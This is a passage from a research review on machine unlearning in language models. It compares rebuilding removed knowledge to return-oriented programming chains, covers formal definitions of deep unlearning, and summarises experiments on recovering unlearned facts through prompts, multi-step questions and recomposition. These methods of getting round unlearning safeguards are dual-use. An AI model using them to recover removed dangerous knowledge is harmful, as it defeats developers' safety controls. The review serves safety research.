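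Researchers have repeatedly attacked such loose rules. The survey *Control-Flow Integrity* (2016) cites *Stitching the Gadgets*, whose subtitle refers to the "ineffectiveness" of coarse-grained protection. Compilers can apply stricter rules, but these may also block legitimate behaviour. *A Practical Guideline and Taxonomy to LLVM's Control Flow Integrity* (2025) cites a bug report that LLVM, a widely used compiler, inserted invalid checks when programmers used a standard C++ feature.

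A shadow stack also needs protection. Some small embedded chips have no dedicated hardware to protect it, so an attacker who can write to memory might change both copies of the return address. *WATSON* (2026) presents a workaround that uses a chip's debugging hardware to watch the shadow stack for unauthorised changes and can reset the system if one occurs.

In principle, these defences are a better answer to ROP than debloating, because they block the step that every chain depends on. But many computers that could use them still do not. *Enable Shadow Stack by Default on x86_64* (2026), a proposal for the Linux distribution Fedora, lists support in Intel processors from the 11th generation and AMD processors from Zen 3. Software support is also common. According to *Add x86_64 Shadow Stack support for Linux*, a proposal on a Python forum, Fedora has compiled its programs to be compatible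 with shadow stacks since 2018, and Ubuntu apparently since version 24.04.

The Linux kernel relies on the software that loads a compatible program to switch the protection on, according to the kernel documentation in *Control-flow Enforcement Technology (CET) Shadow Stack*. On most Linux systems, that software is part of GNU libc. Lu (2023) left the protection off by default in *x86/cet*, a change to that library, because some supposedly compatible programs crashed or misbehaved with it.

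Under Fedora's plan, a single unmarked library loaded at startup leaves the whole program without a shadow stack, though the program otherwise runs normally. If a protected program tries to load an unmarked library later, the load fails. Neither Firefox nor Chrome was compatible when Fedora published the proposal in July 2026, although browsers are among the programs most exposed to hostile input. The plan also leaves out indirect branch tracking.

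Fedora planned to turn on shadow stacks in version 45, but members of its engineering committee objected that this could break Nvidia graphics drivers and common Python packages. According to the committee's ticket, Fedora's *Change* (2026), the committee unanimously approved the plan on 28 July but postponed it to version 46, on condition that developers first fix those two problems. In September, Moeini (2026), in *[PATCH v2] x86_64*, proposed adding shadow stack support to musl, a C library used as an alternative to GNU libc.

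## Formal arguments for and against rebuilding removed knowledge

Deriving removed knowledge from retained knowledge is a language model's equivalent of rebuilding a deleted function from gadgets. Logic gives exact conditions for when this is possible, but statistics gives reasons to expect that some removed knowledge will stay gone.

### Tigers, cats and zebras

Shumailov and colleagues divide a model's knowledge into axioms, which are its smallest units, and theorems, which combine them. Their example has six axioms (ear, eye, tail, big, striped and gallops) and three theorems:

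cat = ear + eye + tail

tiger = cat + big + striped

zebra = big + striped + gallops

If a developer removes "tiger" perfectly, all six axioms remain, because "cat" needs the first three and "zebra" needs the others. Removing "striped" as well would leave the model unable to describe a zebra. Exact unlearning leaves the same axioms behind, since a model that had never seen a tiger would still have learned about stripes from zebras. Shumailov and colleagues conclude that no unlearning method can solve the problem, because no method can remove a topic more thoroughly than never training on it.

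They use this argument to support a claim about prompts. Language models can pick up a new task from a description in the prompt, an ability known as in-context learning. "Ununlearning" is their name for using it to give a model knowledge that the developer removed or that the model never had. If M is the original model, M̂ is the model after unlearning and X̂ is a set of inputs about the removed topic, they claim that

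M(X̂) ≈ M̂(prompt + X̂).

With the right prompt, in other words, the unlearned model behaves roughly as the original did.

This is a claim about outside supply, and the tiger example gives little support to the separate claim about recomposition. The prompt supplies the definition of a tiger, which is exactly what the developer removed. Shumailov and colleagues call this definition a theorem, but it does not follow from the axioms the way a theorem of geometry does. Six features can combine in 63 ways, and the features alone don't indicate which combinations exist in nature. A model that kept only the axioms could describe a big, striped cat on request, but it would have no basis for inferring that such an animal exists. The example does show that if the model has kept the parts, outside supply can take as little as one sentence.

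Shumailov and colleagues' other example comes closer to recomposition, because the model would have to supply the method itself. A developer removes all information about what a bomb is, and a user describes one by its properties under a different name. They argue that the model could then work out how to make it if it can reason and still has enough knowledge of chemistry. However, they report no experiment, and whether a model would have enough knowledge is the point in dispute.

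*Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2024) describes a privacy example in which a developer retrains a model without one person's records but keeps the records of similar people. A user then enters that person's address and demographic details. The model combines these details with a pattern it learned from the other people's records to infer something about the person's health.

The same paper has an example that looks like recomposition but probably isn't. The image generator CommonCanvas was trained only on pictures with Creative Commons licences, which excluded the copyrighted images of Mickey Mouse. It could still draw something very like him, but the licensed pictures included people's own photographs of the character, from places such as Disney World.

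### When a removed fact follows from the others

Wu and colleagues define recomposition precisely for facts connected by logical rules. They write each fact as a triple, so (Camila Flores, child, Wyatt Ross) means that Camila's child is Wyatt. Let K be the set of facts a model knows before unlearning, and let U be the facts that an unlearning method removes, so that K ∖ U is what remains. R is a set of rules, each of which derives one fact from others. The deductive closure Ω(K ∖ U, R) contains all the remaining facts, plus everything that anyone could derive from them by applying the rules as many times as they like. A method deeply unlearns a fact k if

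k ∉ Ω(K ∖ U, R),

where ∉ means "is not in". If a method removes k but k is still in the closure, Wu and colleagues call the unlearning superficial.

In their family example, k is the fact that Camila's child is Wyatt. The model also knows that Wyatt's father is Xavier Ross, that Camila's husband is Xavier, and that Xavier's wife is Camila. One of the rules is

(X, husband, Z) ∧ (Y, father, Z) → (X, child, Y).

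The symbol ∧ means "and", so the rule is that if X's husband is Z and Y's father is Z, then Y is X's child. When X is Camila, Z is Xavier and Y is Wyatt, the two conditions are facts the model still has, and the conclusion is k. Removing only k is therefore superficial. If the developer also removes the fact about Wyatt's father, the remaining facts are only about Camila and Xavier's marriage, and k no longer follows.

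A developer could achieve deep unlearning by deleting everything, so Wu and colleagues also define a minimal version. A set of deletions is minimal if no smaller part of it would deeply unlearn the fact. Removing k along with the father and wife facts deeply unlearns k but is not minimal, because the developer could have kept the wife fact.

More than one set can be minimal. In the family example, the developer could keep the father fact and remove the marriage instead. If another rule lets anyone infer that Camila's husband is Xavier from the fact that Xavier's wife is Camila, the developer has to remove both facts about the marriage. This set is also minimal, since putting back either fact would restore k, but it requires three deletions instead of two. The better choice depends on which facts the model's users need.

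Choosing which facts to delete becomes harder as the connections between them multiply. To remove k, a developer has to delete at least one fact from every derivation of it. One deletion may break several derivations, but the deleted fact may itself be derivable from others that remain. Finding the smallest set of deletions that works is at least as hard as the hitting set problem, which asks for the fewest items that include at least one from each of many groups. That problem is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time.

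Wu and colleagues encountered a similar difficulty when scoring unlearning methods. Their measure of success, recall, is the share of a minimal set that a method has removed, using whichever minimal set gives the best score:

recall = the maximum, over all minimal sets U*, of |U ∩ U*| / |U*|.

Here U ∩ U* contains the facts in both sets, and the vertical bars count facts. Finding the best U* can be NP-hard, so their program approximates it. For each way of deriving k, the program removes one randomly chosen fact used in that derivation. It then treats each removed fact as a new target and repeats these steps. Finally, it puts back any fact whose removal was unnecessary. Running the program many times on a dataset of invented families produced between 6 and 17 different minimal sets for more than half of the facts. Some single facts required more than ten deletions.

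Logicians studied this problem long before anyone applied it to language models. *From Doyle to AGM* (2026), a survey of research on belief revision, describes contraction, an operation from a framework that Alchourrón and colleagues published in 1985. Contraction means giving up a belief so that it no longer follows from the remaining ones, which may require giving up other beliefs too. *Unlearning as Ablation* (2025) proposes removing a scientific result together with its "forget-closure", which includes paraphrases, intermediate results that imply it and longer chains of reasoning that lead to it. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026) extends such tests beyond family relationships to six general types of inference.

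Deep unlearning and exact unlearning can conflict. *The Term "Machine Unlearning" Is Overused in LLMs* (2026) points out that exact unlearning removes a derived ability only to the extent that a model retrained without the forget set would lack it. If the forget set contains only k, the retrained model could still name Wyatt's father. Exact unlearning therefore requires keeping this fact, but deep unlearning may require removing it.

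The definition of deep unlearning also depends on a complete list of rules. Wu and colleagues could write all 48 rules for their invented families, but nobody has such a list for biology or computer security. A developer who overlooks a rule will leave some derivations intact. The definition also ignores how likely a conclusion is. Mount Fuji's crater does not prove that it is a volcano, so the closure excludes that conclusion, yet a model could guess it. In other cases the definition is too strict, because the closure includes conclusions that take hundreds of steps to reach and that a real model might never find.

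### Facts that have to be observed

If no rule leads to a fact, a model has to learn it by seeing it. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, distinguish systematic facts, which follow from rules, from arbitrary facts, which do not. The fact that 572 is less than 120,523 is systematic, because a model that has learned to compare numbers will get it right without having seen that pair. Their example of an arbitrary statement is that Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich for lunch last Tuesday at Salumeria. General knowledge makes this plausible but can't settle whether it happened.

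Kalai and Vempala use the distinction to prove a lower limit on how often a model states falsehoods if it is calibrated, meaning that its probabilities match how often things are true. The limit depends on the share of arbitrary facts that appear exactly once in the training data. This share is a good estimate of how much the data missed, for the same reason that a birdwatcher who has seen many species only once should expect to find more. A calibrated model must make false statements about arbitrary facts at a rate close to that share or higher, even if the training data contain no errors. If half of the facts appear only once, about half or more of the model's statements of this kind will be false.

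The proof assumes that all unseen statements are, on average, equally likely to be true. Under that assumption, a model has no basis for choosing the true statement over the false ones. The same would apply to an arbitrary fact that a developer had fully removed, and better reasoning would not help. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* notes that a model retrained without a particular phone number might still produce it, because it has learned what phone numbers look like. But the model could not tell that this number was the right one.

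Whether a fact is arbitrary depends on what else the model knows. The World Health Organization's founding date does not follow from general history, but a model could infer it from the fact that the organisation celebrated its fiftieth anniversary in 1998. Likewise, nobody could work out who Camila's child is from general knowledge of families, but two other arbitrary facts imply the answer. A developer who wants to remove an arbitrary fact permanently still has to find any retained facts that imply it, which should be much easier for an isolated detail than for a topic with connections throughout a field.

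### Statements that can be discovered

Many scientific results are neither arbitrary nor provable from what people already know. Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026) point out in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* that Kalai and Vempala's assumptions leave a model almost no chance of discovering a new truth. Those assumptions are that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true and that false ones vastly outnumber true ones.

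Uzunoglu and colleagues therefore add a middle category called the frontier. It contains unseen statements that the training data make plausible but do not settle. Each has a probability between α and β of being true. Statements that the training data settle completely belong with the observed facts, as part of their closure. The remaining unseen statements are arbitrary, as in the original theory.

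Because the data do not determine which frontier statements are true, a model that produces discoveries will also produce falsehoods. Uzunoglu and colleagues show that the expected ratio of discoveries to falsehoods on the frontier is between α/(1 − α) and β/(1 − β). If every frontier statement has an even chance of being true, the model will produce on average one falsehood for each discovery.

They also set limits on the total amount of discovery. Let μ be the share of training examples that contain a fact seen only once, and let ρ be the fraction of the model's unseen statements that are arbitrary instead of on the frontier. Leaving out corrections for poor calibration and limited data, the expected share of the model's output that consists of discoveries is

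at least α(1 − ρ)μ and at most βμ.

For example, if α is 0.2, β is 0.5, ρ is 0.5 and μ is 0.4, discoveries make up between 4 and 20 percent of the output. Facts that appear only once in the training data raise both limits because they indicate that the data do not cover the whole subject. A model trained on such data gives more probability to statements that are not in the data, and some of those are true.

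Uzunoglu and colleagues tested this prediction on two open models, gpt-oss-20b and Gemma 3 12B. In the materials experiment, they trained the models on a November 2024 version of a database of known materials. They then gave the models the chemical elements, desired properties and partial crystal structure of materials added to the database later, and asked for the exact formula of each. They varied the share of training examples whose combination of elements appeared only once. As this share rose from none to all, the proportion of materials that gpt-oss-20b identified at least once in 16 attempts rose from 21.3 to 27.8 percent. In the genomics experiment, the models had to find a single change to a DNA sequence that would produce a given pattern of activity in three types of cell. Success again rose with the share of rare examples.

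The trend disappeared when the researchers repeated the training data three or five times, which made the models less well calibrated. When they tested gpt-oss-20b on materials more like those in its training data, discoveries and falsehoods rose together. The theory predicts both results.

Neither experiment involved unlearning, but both are relevant because the models had never seen the answers, as would be true of a model after exact unlearning. They show that a model can sometimes recover specific facts about the physical world that do not follow strictly from its training data, but that it usually fails, even with 16 attempts. Uzunoglu and colleagues counted only exact matches, so they may have missed other valid answers. Their theory does not show whether any particular topic is on the frontier, because they have no practical way to estimate α and β.

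### Are the parts universal?

Shacham found a single set of gadgets that can replace any deleted function. No set of retained facts can rebuild all deleted knowledge, because arbitrary facts do not follow from other facts. This counts against the ROP prediction as a general rule, so researchers have to examine each topic individually.

In formal subjects, algorithms and mathematical results follow from definitions and logic, so a model that can still reason has the material it needs to rebuild them. Derivations can be very hard to find, but models have become good at finding them. Uzunoglu and colleagues cite Levent Alpöge, who in July 2026 used Claude Fable 5 to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a well-known open problem in algebra. Nobody had found one before, so the model could not have memorised it. A laboratory technique is different because some of its details have to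 be measured. The warning by Barez and colleagues that models could rebuild removed abilities is therefore easier to justify for security exploits than for chemistry.

Redundancy supports the prediction. Shacham wrote that he could have built his gadgets from other fragments, though less conveniently. Many facts can also be derived in several ways, so deleting one supporting fact often doesn't stop them from being derived. Barez and colleagues suggest, but do not test, that a model that loses one route to a harmful result might find another.

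### Does legitimate use need the parts?

Ordinary users need the knowledge from which someone might rebuild a dangerous topic, just as ordinary programs need the code in which gadgets occur. This close similarity supports the prediction. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* observes that a developer could prevent an image generator from drawing Spiderman by removing comic books, spiders, the colours red and blue, and the human form. Those removals would also prevent the generator from drawing many other things.

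*You Can't Have It Both Ways* (2026) proves a version of this trade-off for image generators. Let ε measure how much of the removed concept survives and γ measure the damage to neighbouring concepts, with zero being perfect in both cases. Let κ measure how closely the removed concept is entangled with its neighbours, and let L be a positive constant. Under the theorem's conditions,

γ ≥ κ(1 − ε)/L.

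If the concepts are entangled at all, κ is greater than zero, and perfect removal (ε = 0) must cause some damage. The results of 13 unlearning methods were consistent with this limit. The theorem covers how a model represents concepts and does not deal with reasoning, so it supports only this part of the comparison.

Newer unlearning methods try to reduce the damage to benign knowledge. *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models* presents a method that runs benign questions from the same field as the dangerous knowledge through the model, identifies the main patterns in its activations, and uses them to determine which knowledge to protect. If such methods succeed, the model will retain more benign science for users, but also more of the material needed to rebuild the removed knowledge.

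Developers may also have safety reasons for keeping the parts. Barez and colleagues note that a model that doesn't understand security flaws in detail might fail to recognise and avoid them in new situations.

The similarity is weaker for components with hardly any use outside the dangerous topic, such as those WMDP focuses on, because a developer can remove them with little harm to the model's other abilities.

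### Who combines the parts, and how reliably?

An ROP attacker works out the chain in advance, and the processor then runs each instruction exactly as written. Roemer and colleagues automated the planning with their compiler. An attacker with a copy of the program can test the chain and correct it before using it.

Language models are less reliable. If a model gets each step of an argument right 95 percent of the time, and its mistakes are independent, it will complete 20 steps without an error only about 36 percent of the time. In the experiment by Zhao and colleagues, three small models never recovered 9 of 20 unlearned algorithms without hints. This counts against the prediction, although less so as models improve. Errors also matter less when the model can check its own work, for instance by running a program it has written, because it can discard its mistakes and try again.

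Checking is harder when the answer depends on the physical world. A user who receives 16 candidate materials, at most one of them correct, still needs a laboratory to test them. An expert may be able to rule out most of them without one, but a novice probably can't.

Rebuilding is easier with a model than with gadgets in one respect. Shacham had to search libc and choose his fragments by hand, whereas a model can retrieve relevant facts without anyone knowing which ones it has kept. Models are also harder to defend, because defenders can scan a program for gadgets but have no comparable way to list every fact in a model or every inference it can make.

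### Who supplies the plan?

The largest difference between the two cases is that an ROP attacker already knows what computation to run and sends the whole plan as input. Unlearning is meant to remove knowledge of what to do, which the ROP attacker never needed to get from the program. If a user lacks that knowledge, the model would have to find the plan as well as carry it out, which counts strongly against the prediction that removed knowledge can be rebuilt.

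Uzunoglu and colleagues measured how much a plan can help. Without one, the gpt-oss-20b models trained entirely on rare examples identified 27.8 percent of the new materials. The researchers then gave them some or all of a written line of reasoning that led to the answer, which Claude Opus 5 had produced after being given the answer. The first quarter of the text made no difference, but half of it raised the success rate to 56.4 percent. The full text raised it to 97.3 percent, though it left the models little to work out. Hints also helped the models that Zhao and colleagues tested to recover unlearned algorithms.

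An expert who knows the general approach but needs help with particular steps is in much the same position as an ROP attacker. Unlearning offers less protection against this person, because the model only has to fill gaps using knowledge its developer meant to keep. A novice may know the goal, which is often public even when the method is secret, but not the steps. Knowing the goal still helps, because the novice can use it to direct the model's search.

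Every hint from the user also supplies information from outside the model. If researchers describe the removed method in detail, their experiment therefore mostly measures whether the model can follow instructions. To test recomposition, they have to state the goal and leave the model to find the method.

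## Experiments on facts that imply one another

Deep unlearning removes a fact so that nobody can deduce it from the facts that remain. To test for it, researchers need to know which facts a model holds and which rules connect them. Both are known for the fictional families that Wu and colleagues created in 2024. The dataset has 100 people across four generations, with 400 family relationships, such as father or niece, and 300 biographical facts about birth years, birthplaces and jobs. Its 48 rules connect only the family relationships.

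### The cost of removing one family fact

Wu and colleagues first trained four language models on these facts: GPT2-XL (1.5 billion parameters), Phi-1.5 (1.3 billion), and versions of Llama 2 (7 billion) and Llama 3 (8 billion). They then chose 55 family facts, five for each of 11 relationships, and unlearned each one separately.

The experiments covered gradient ascent and three other methods. Negative preference optimization (NPO) treats the fact as an unwanted answer and makes it less likely than it was in the original model. The task vector method trains a copy of the model on the fact until the copy overfits, then subtracts the resulting change from the original parameters. The fourth method, Who's Harry Potter, also overfits a copy, but uses it only to lower the probability of certain words as the original model generates text.

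None of these methods receives the rules or the supporting facts, so the experiment tests whether removing a fact from a model also makes it forget the facts that imply the removed one, without making it forget much else.

Besides recall, the share of a minimal set of deletions that a method has removed, they measured accuracy, the share of all the other facts that the model still knows. If K is the set of facts before unlearning, U is the set the method removed and U* is the minimal set that gives the best recall, then

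accuracy = |(K ∖ U*) ∖ U| / |K ∖ U*|.

An ideal method would score 1 on both recall and accuracy. Wu and colleagues varied how strongly each method unlearned and measured the accuracy that remained once recall reached 0.8. The best average accuracy was 0.77, from gradient ascent on Llama 2. That model lost 23 percent of the other facts, about 160, to forget one. With gentler settings that kept accuracy at 0.8, no method's average recall exceeded 0.75.

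Even a recall of 0.8 is a lenient standard, because the target still follows from the remaining facts unless a method removes every fact in at least one minimal set. Complete deep unlearning would probably have caused a loss of more than 23 percent.

Gradient ascent removed the target fact alone with little other damage. Trying to also remove the facts that imply it caused more damage, mainly to related knowledge. When gradient ascent reached a recall of 0.8, the two Llama models kept more than 80 percent of the biographical facts but only about 60 percent of the family facts.

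Three of the methods did better on the larger models. At a recall of 0.8, NPO left an accuracy of 0.53 on GPT2-XL and 0.41 on Phi-1.5, compared with 0.69 and 0.74 on the Llama models. Who's Harry Potter did badly on all four. Wu and colleagues suggest that larger models have a better grasp of how facts are connected, so forgetting one fact affects the right related facts. The evidence is thin because they compared only four models, which differed in more than size, and the task vector method's recall at a fixed accuracy did not improve on the larger ones. If the explanation is correct, deep unlearning would be somewhat easier in larger models, although they are usually also better at reasoning from whatever is left.

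Wu and colleagues questioned each model about one fact at a time, and a program applied the rules to its answers. They did not ask any model to deduce the missing fact.

### Inferring real facts from uncertain evidence

Most real-world inferences do not follow strict rules, so *Do LLMs Really Forget?* replaces the list of rules with a judge. The researchers used YAGO3-10, a collection of more than a million facts, mostly from Wikipedia and Wikidata. For each of two models, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, they chose 200 facts that the model knew and tried to remove them with five unlearning methods.

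They then asked the unlearned model about related facts, following connections up to three steps from the subject of the removed fact, and kept the statements it affirmed with enough confidence. A separate reasoning model, OpenAI's o4-mini, received only those statements and rated from 0 to 5 how strongly they supported the removed fact. If s is the rating before unlearning and s′ the rating afterwards, then

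forgetting score = the average of (s − s′)/s.

A score of 1 means that the judge can no longer infer any of the facts, and 0 means that unlearning made no difference.

The methods scored better when the researchers tested only the removed fact. Taking related facts into account lowered the score by at least 20 percent in most settings, and by over 30 percent in more than half. After unlearning, for example, one model gave an uncertain answer about whether the firm B+H Architects had created Brookfield Place in Toronto. It still answered that the firm is known for Brookfield Office Properties, and that this company owns Brookfield Place. These two facts do not prove who created the building, but the judge could make a reasonable guess from them.

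The judge's ratings correlated strongly with those of three PhD students on a sample of 50 facts. They sometimes disagreed because the students overlooked connections among 50 to 100 supporting statements, and sometimes because the judge missed an inference that took several steps. The scores are therefore only estimates of what a determined person could work out.

Models that kept at least 80 percent of their answers about neighbouring facts usually kept most of the supporting facts too. One version of NPO was an exception on Llama 3, where it removed about 94 percent of the supporting facts and left about 94 percent of the neighbouring answers unchanged. On Qwen2.5, the same version removed less than 4 percent of the supporting facts. Selective removal is therefore possible without specifying which facts to remove, but developers can't rely on it.

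### Finding the supporting facts and cutting them

*Making LLMs Truly Forget* (September 2026) deliberately removes supporting facts. Its test material comes from the seven Harry Potter novels, which are probably in language models' training data. One removed fact might be that Ron and Ginny Weasley are siblings, which follows from Arthur Weasley being the father of both.

The method first searches for such supporting paths. It prompts the model for facts about the target's subject, then for facts about each person or thing in the answer, and continues until it reaches the target's object or a step limit. It also follows up names that appear in the model's intermediate layers but not in its answer. On Gemma 4 31B, these extra names raised the share of targets with at least one supporting path from 76 to 93 percent. Another language model then discards paths that connect the subject and object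 without supporting the target.

Removing one fact is enough to break a path, so the method looks for the cheapest set of facts that breaks all the paths. If c(t) is the model's confidence in fact t, it chooses the set C that minimises

the sum of c(t) over every fact t in C,

provided that C contains at least one fact from each path. The method uses confidence as a rough measure of what users would lose, so it prefers to remove facts that the model holds less firmly. Mathematicians call this a minimum cut, and computers can find one quickly, even though choosing the smallest set of deletions is NP-hard in general. The shortcut works because the method treats each inference as a single chain from subject to object. It can miss an inference that also needs facts from elsewhere.

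The researchers chose the 100 targets with the most supporting paths. The minimum cut added 136 facts to the forget set for Qwen3.5 27B and 132 for Gemma. Removing every supporting fact that the search found would have added 516 for Qwen and 539 for Gemma.

For scoring, a path's confidence is the model's lowest confidence in any fact in the path. A path scores 1 if the model now gets any fact in it wrong. Otherwise, it scores the proportion by which the path's confidence has fallen. The table shows the results for NPO combined with a retain term.

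| What the method tried to remove | Qwen: path-breaking score | Qwen: neighbouring answers unchanged | Gemma: path-breaking score | Gemma: neighbouring answers unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targets only | 0.555 | 94.8% | 0.387 | 92.6% |
| Targets and minimum cut | 0.883 | 89.1% | 0.583 | 84.4% |
| Targets and all supporting facts found | 0.947 | 61.3% | 0.999 | 19.6% |

The minimum cut broke or weakened most of the paths on Qwen and did modest damage to neighbouring facts. It was less effective on Gemma, where the search had found only about half as many valid paths as in the researchers' own network of facts from the novels. Removing all the supporting facts did far more damage. After gradient ascent, or NPO without a retain term, Gemma lost all its answers about neighbouring facts and scored zero on a test of general reasoning.

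The minimum cut can also lower reasoning scores. Gemma scored 0.814 on the reasoning test before unlearning. Gradient ascent with a retain term reduced this to 0.744 when only the targets were unlearned and to 0.590 with the minimum cut.

Part of the improvement came from more training. When the researchers gave target-only unlearning as many examples as the minimum cut on Qwen, the cut still scored higher with all five methods, but by only 0.033 to 0.167. It also did more damage to neighbouring facts every time. The average score on Qwen fell as the number of targets grew, from 0.99 for 50 targets to 0.92 for 100 and 0.73 for 200. The researchers suggest that the search covered less of the support for the additional targets.

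These results count against the ROP prediction for ordinary facts. Libc has many interchangeable gadgets, but on Qwen, removing 136 supporting facts broke or weakened most of the known routes to 100 targets. But the score covers only routes in the network built from the novels, and it does not measure whether anyone could still infer the target. It also counts a route as broken if the model gives a wrong answer, even if the fact is still in its parameters.

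### When the removed fact is a step towards another answer

Some multi-step tests use the removed fact as one of the steps toward a different answer, whereas in the family example, retained facts lead to the removed fact itself.

In an example from *Breaking Chains* (Choi, Park and colleagues, 2024), a model unlearns that Elon Musk is the chief executive of Tesla and is then asked where Tesla's chief executive was born. To work out the answer, the model needs to know who runs Tesla, which is the fact it should have lost. A correct answer therefore suggests that the fact is still in the model's parameters, not that the model has rebuilt it.

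Choi and colleagues unlearned single facts and then asked questions that needed two to four facts, usually including one they had removed. They measured how often the correct answer ranked first among the model's predictions. On Llama 3.1 8B, NPO with further training on retained facts lowered this rate from 99.2 to 66.8 percent for direct questions, but only from 98.1 to 90.0 percent for the multi-step questions.

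The small drop is consistent with leftover knowledge, but a model may instead have read that Tesla's chief executive was born in Pretoria and linked the two without using Musk's name. On the smaller Phi-3.5 Mini, performance on the multi-step questions rose from 81.4 to 88.5 percent after unlearning, while performance on the direct questions fell from 89.1 to 36.6 percent. Performance also rose by a similar amount on multi-step questions that used only retained facts, so the further training had probably made the model better at this type of question in general.

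Choi and colleagues propose a safeguard that splits a multi-step question into single-step questions and refuses to answer if the unlearned model's answer to any of them is highly uncertain. This suits the Tesla question, because one of the steps is the removed fact, but it would do little against recomposition. Someone who wants to identify Camila's child can ask who her husband is and who Wyatt's father is. The model's uncertainty is low for both answers because unlearning did not target those facts.

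*GONE* (Dahal, Balasubramaniam and Xiong, March 2026) uses chains of the same kind, drawn from Wikidata. For example, a model might unlearn who directed a film and then be asked about the director's country. The paper also introduces an unlearning method that finds ten facts closely related to the target and trains the model to keep them. The method does not remove supporting facts. The paper's test of retained knowledge uses only facts at least four steps from the removed answer, and there is no known way for a model to rebuild the answer from them.

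Dahal and colleagues score forgetting by how little of the correct answer appears in the model's reply. On Llama 3 8B, their method raised the score for multi-step questions from 0.112 to 1.000, while NPO reached only 0.406. The model appeared to lose little of what it was meant to retain, as the score for retained facts fell from 0.728 to 0.698 with their method, but rose to 0.938 with NPO. On Mistral 7B, both methods scored almost 1 on multi-step questions, but the model had already scored 0.582 before unlearning because it got many of them wrong.

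Other measurements in the same paper suggest that the knowledge was not completely removed. After unlearning, Llama still gave the words of the removed answers an average probability of 0.786 on direct questions, down from 0.943. In a separate test of the method's sensitivity to badly chosen neighbours, its forgetting score was only 0.062 for direct questions and 0.223 for multi-step ones, even with the proper neighbours. Replacing 80 percent of these neighbours with unrelated items raised the multi-step score to 0.355. Protecting nearby facts may therefore preserve some of the knowledge that multi-step questions draw on.

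These results do not measure how much harder it became to deduce the removed facts. Dahal and colleagues take failure on multi-step questions as a sign that the model can no longer infer the removed fact, but a model that has lost a director's name will fail a question about the director's country even if the name can be deduced from other facts it retains.

### Six kinds of reasoning

A model can also reach a fact indirectly without following a chain. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning*, from August 2026, tests six unlearning methods on three models with six reasoning structures. A question may require the model to follow a chain, apply a general rule, recognise another name for the same thing, find what two things have in common, eliminate alternatives or reason backwards from a consequence that did not occur. In one example of a chain, a model unlearns that a man called Louis Joseph was a citizen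 of France and is asked on which continent he held citizenship.

The forgetting score compares accuracy on each type of question before and after unlearning:

forgetting score = 100 × (1 − accuracy after / accuracy before).

On Llama 3.1 8B, the task vector method scored 63.5 on chained questions but 27.6 on backward inference, so a developer who tested only chains would have thought it much more effective than the backward inference score suggests. Gradient ascent did not have this weakness on the same model, scoring 82.8 on chains and 88.6 on backward inference. No single structure was hardest for every method, so a good result on one type of question is weak evidence of how a method will do on the others.

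Scores can be low even when no removed knowledge has leaked. In one published example of backward inference, the question states that every student of Dumbledore learns advanced magic and that a certain person does not. The conclusion that this person is not Dumbledore's student follows from the question itself, so a model that had forgotten every Harry Potter book could still reach it. Some scores were negative, down to −43.9 for backward inference with one method on Llama. A negative score means that accuracy rose after unlearning, which leftover knowledge alone can't explain.

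The researchers also found that they could often recover supposedly removed knowledge without supplying new information, and that multi-step questions often worked better than direct ones. They suggest that intact networks of related knowledge allow a model to reconstruct what it lost. Their results do not establish this, because most of their questions require the removed fact as a step, and incomplete removal of that fact would explain the recovery just as well.

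The table classifies the six studies by what their multi-step tests examine.

| Study | Role of the removed fact | What does the reasoning | What the test examines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | Retained facts imply it | A program applies rules | Material for recomposition |
| *Do LLMs Really Forget?* | Retained facts imply it or make it likely | A separate language model | Material for recomposition |
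| *Making LLMs Truly Forget* | Retained facts imply it | Nothing after unlearning; the score tracks confidence in supporting facts | Material for recomposition |
| Choi and colleagues | It is a step towards another answer | The unlearned model | Mainly leftover knowledge |
| Dahal and colleagues | It is a step towards another answer | The unlearned model | Mainly leftover knowledge |
| *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* | It is usually a step towards another answer | The unlearned model | Mainly leftover knowledge |

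### From family trees to technical knowledge

Invented facts give researchers more control than encyclopedic ones. A model can't have read about Camila Flores before the experiment, and the rules determine whether the remaining facts identify her child. But encyclopedic facts are more like technical subjects, because models learn both from many overlapping sources.

In both cases, however, the supporting facts are about as specific as the removed one, and few users would miss them. Experiments on family trees and novels may therefore understate how much useful knowledge would be lost by removing supporting facts in chemistry or computer security, where the support may include broad knowledge that many users need. Dahal and colleagues found that everyday relations, such as what an object is used for, were much harder to unlearn than encyclopedic facts. This suggests that general knowledge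 is harder to remove, although questions about everyday relations can have several correct answers, which complicates the scoring.

The experiments could also make rebuilding look too easy. Most of the inferences take two or three steps, and each step is a short statement that is either true or false. A technical procedure may depend on quantities, timing and the order of many steps, and one mistake can make the result useless. Some of the knowledge it requires is practical skill that nobody has written down as facts. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* therefore limits its conclusions to explicit factual knowledge, and Dahal and colleagues note that their benchmark leaves out more complex reasoning and reasoning across subjects.

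The three studies that bear on recomposition also use something other than the unlearned model to do the reasoning. Zhao and colleagues, for example, used algorithms. The studies therefore show more about what an expert could work out than about what a novice could, since a novice would depend on the model's own reasoning.

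## Experiments on reinventing what was removed

In experiments on reinvention, the unlearned model does the reasoning itself. Researchers remove a method from a model, then test whether the model rediscovers it when given a problem that calls for it.

### A design for the test

*Unlearning as Ablation* proposed such a test in 2025, to study scientific discovery rather than safety. An ablation is an experiment that removes one part of a system to learn what that part was doing. When a model produces a proof, it is hard to tell whether the model derived it or remembered something similar. Removing the result from the model first would help to tell which.

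A researcher would remove a result together with its forget-closure, which is everything that leads to it. The researcher would then check the removal by asking reworded and multi-step questions, looking for traces of the result in the model's activations, and testing whether a little further training brings it back. Finally, the model would try to derive the result again from a permitted set of axioms and tools. For a theorem, a proof assistant such as Lean would automatically check every step of the formal proof. An algorithm would have to pass a hidden set of automated tests.

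The design does not fully specify what the forget-closure includes. Every theorem follows from the axioms, so removing everything that implies a theorem would remove the axioms too. The proposal exempts the axioms but gives no rule for the many results between them and the theorem, and a model's success could depend on which of those results the researcher removes.

The test is also stricter than ordinary unlearning, because it removes the whole forget-closure, whereas a developer would keep many of the supporting results. A model that fails the test might still succeed after ordinary unlearning. Success would therefore be strong evidence that recomposition is possible, but failure would be weak evidence against it. The paper reports no experiments of its own.

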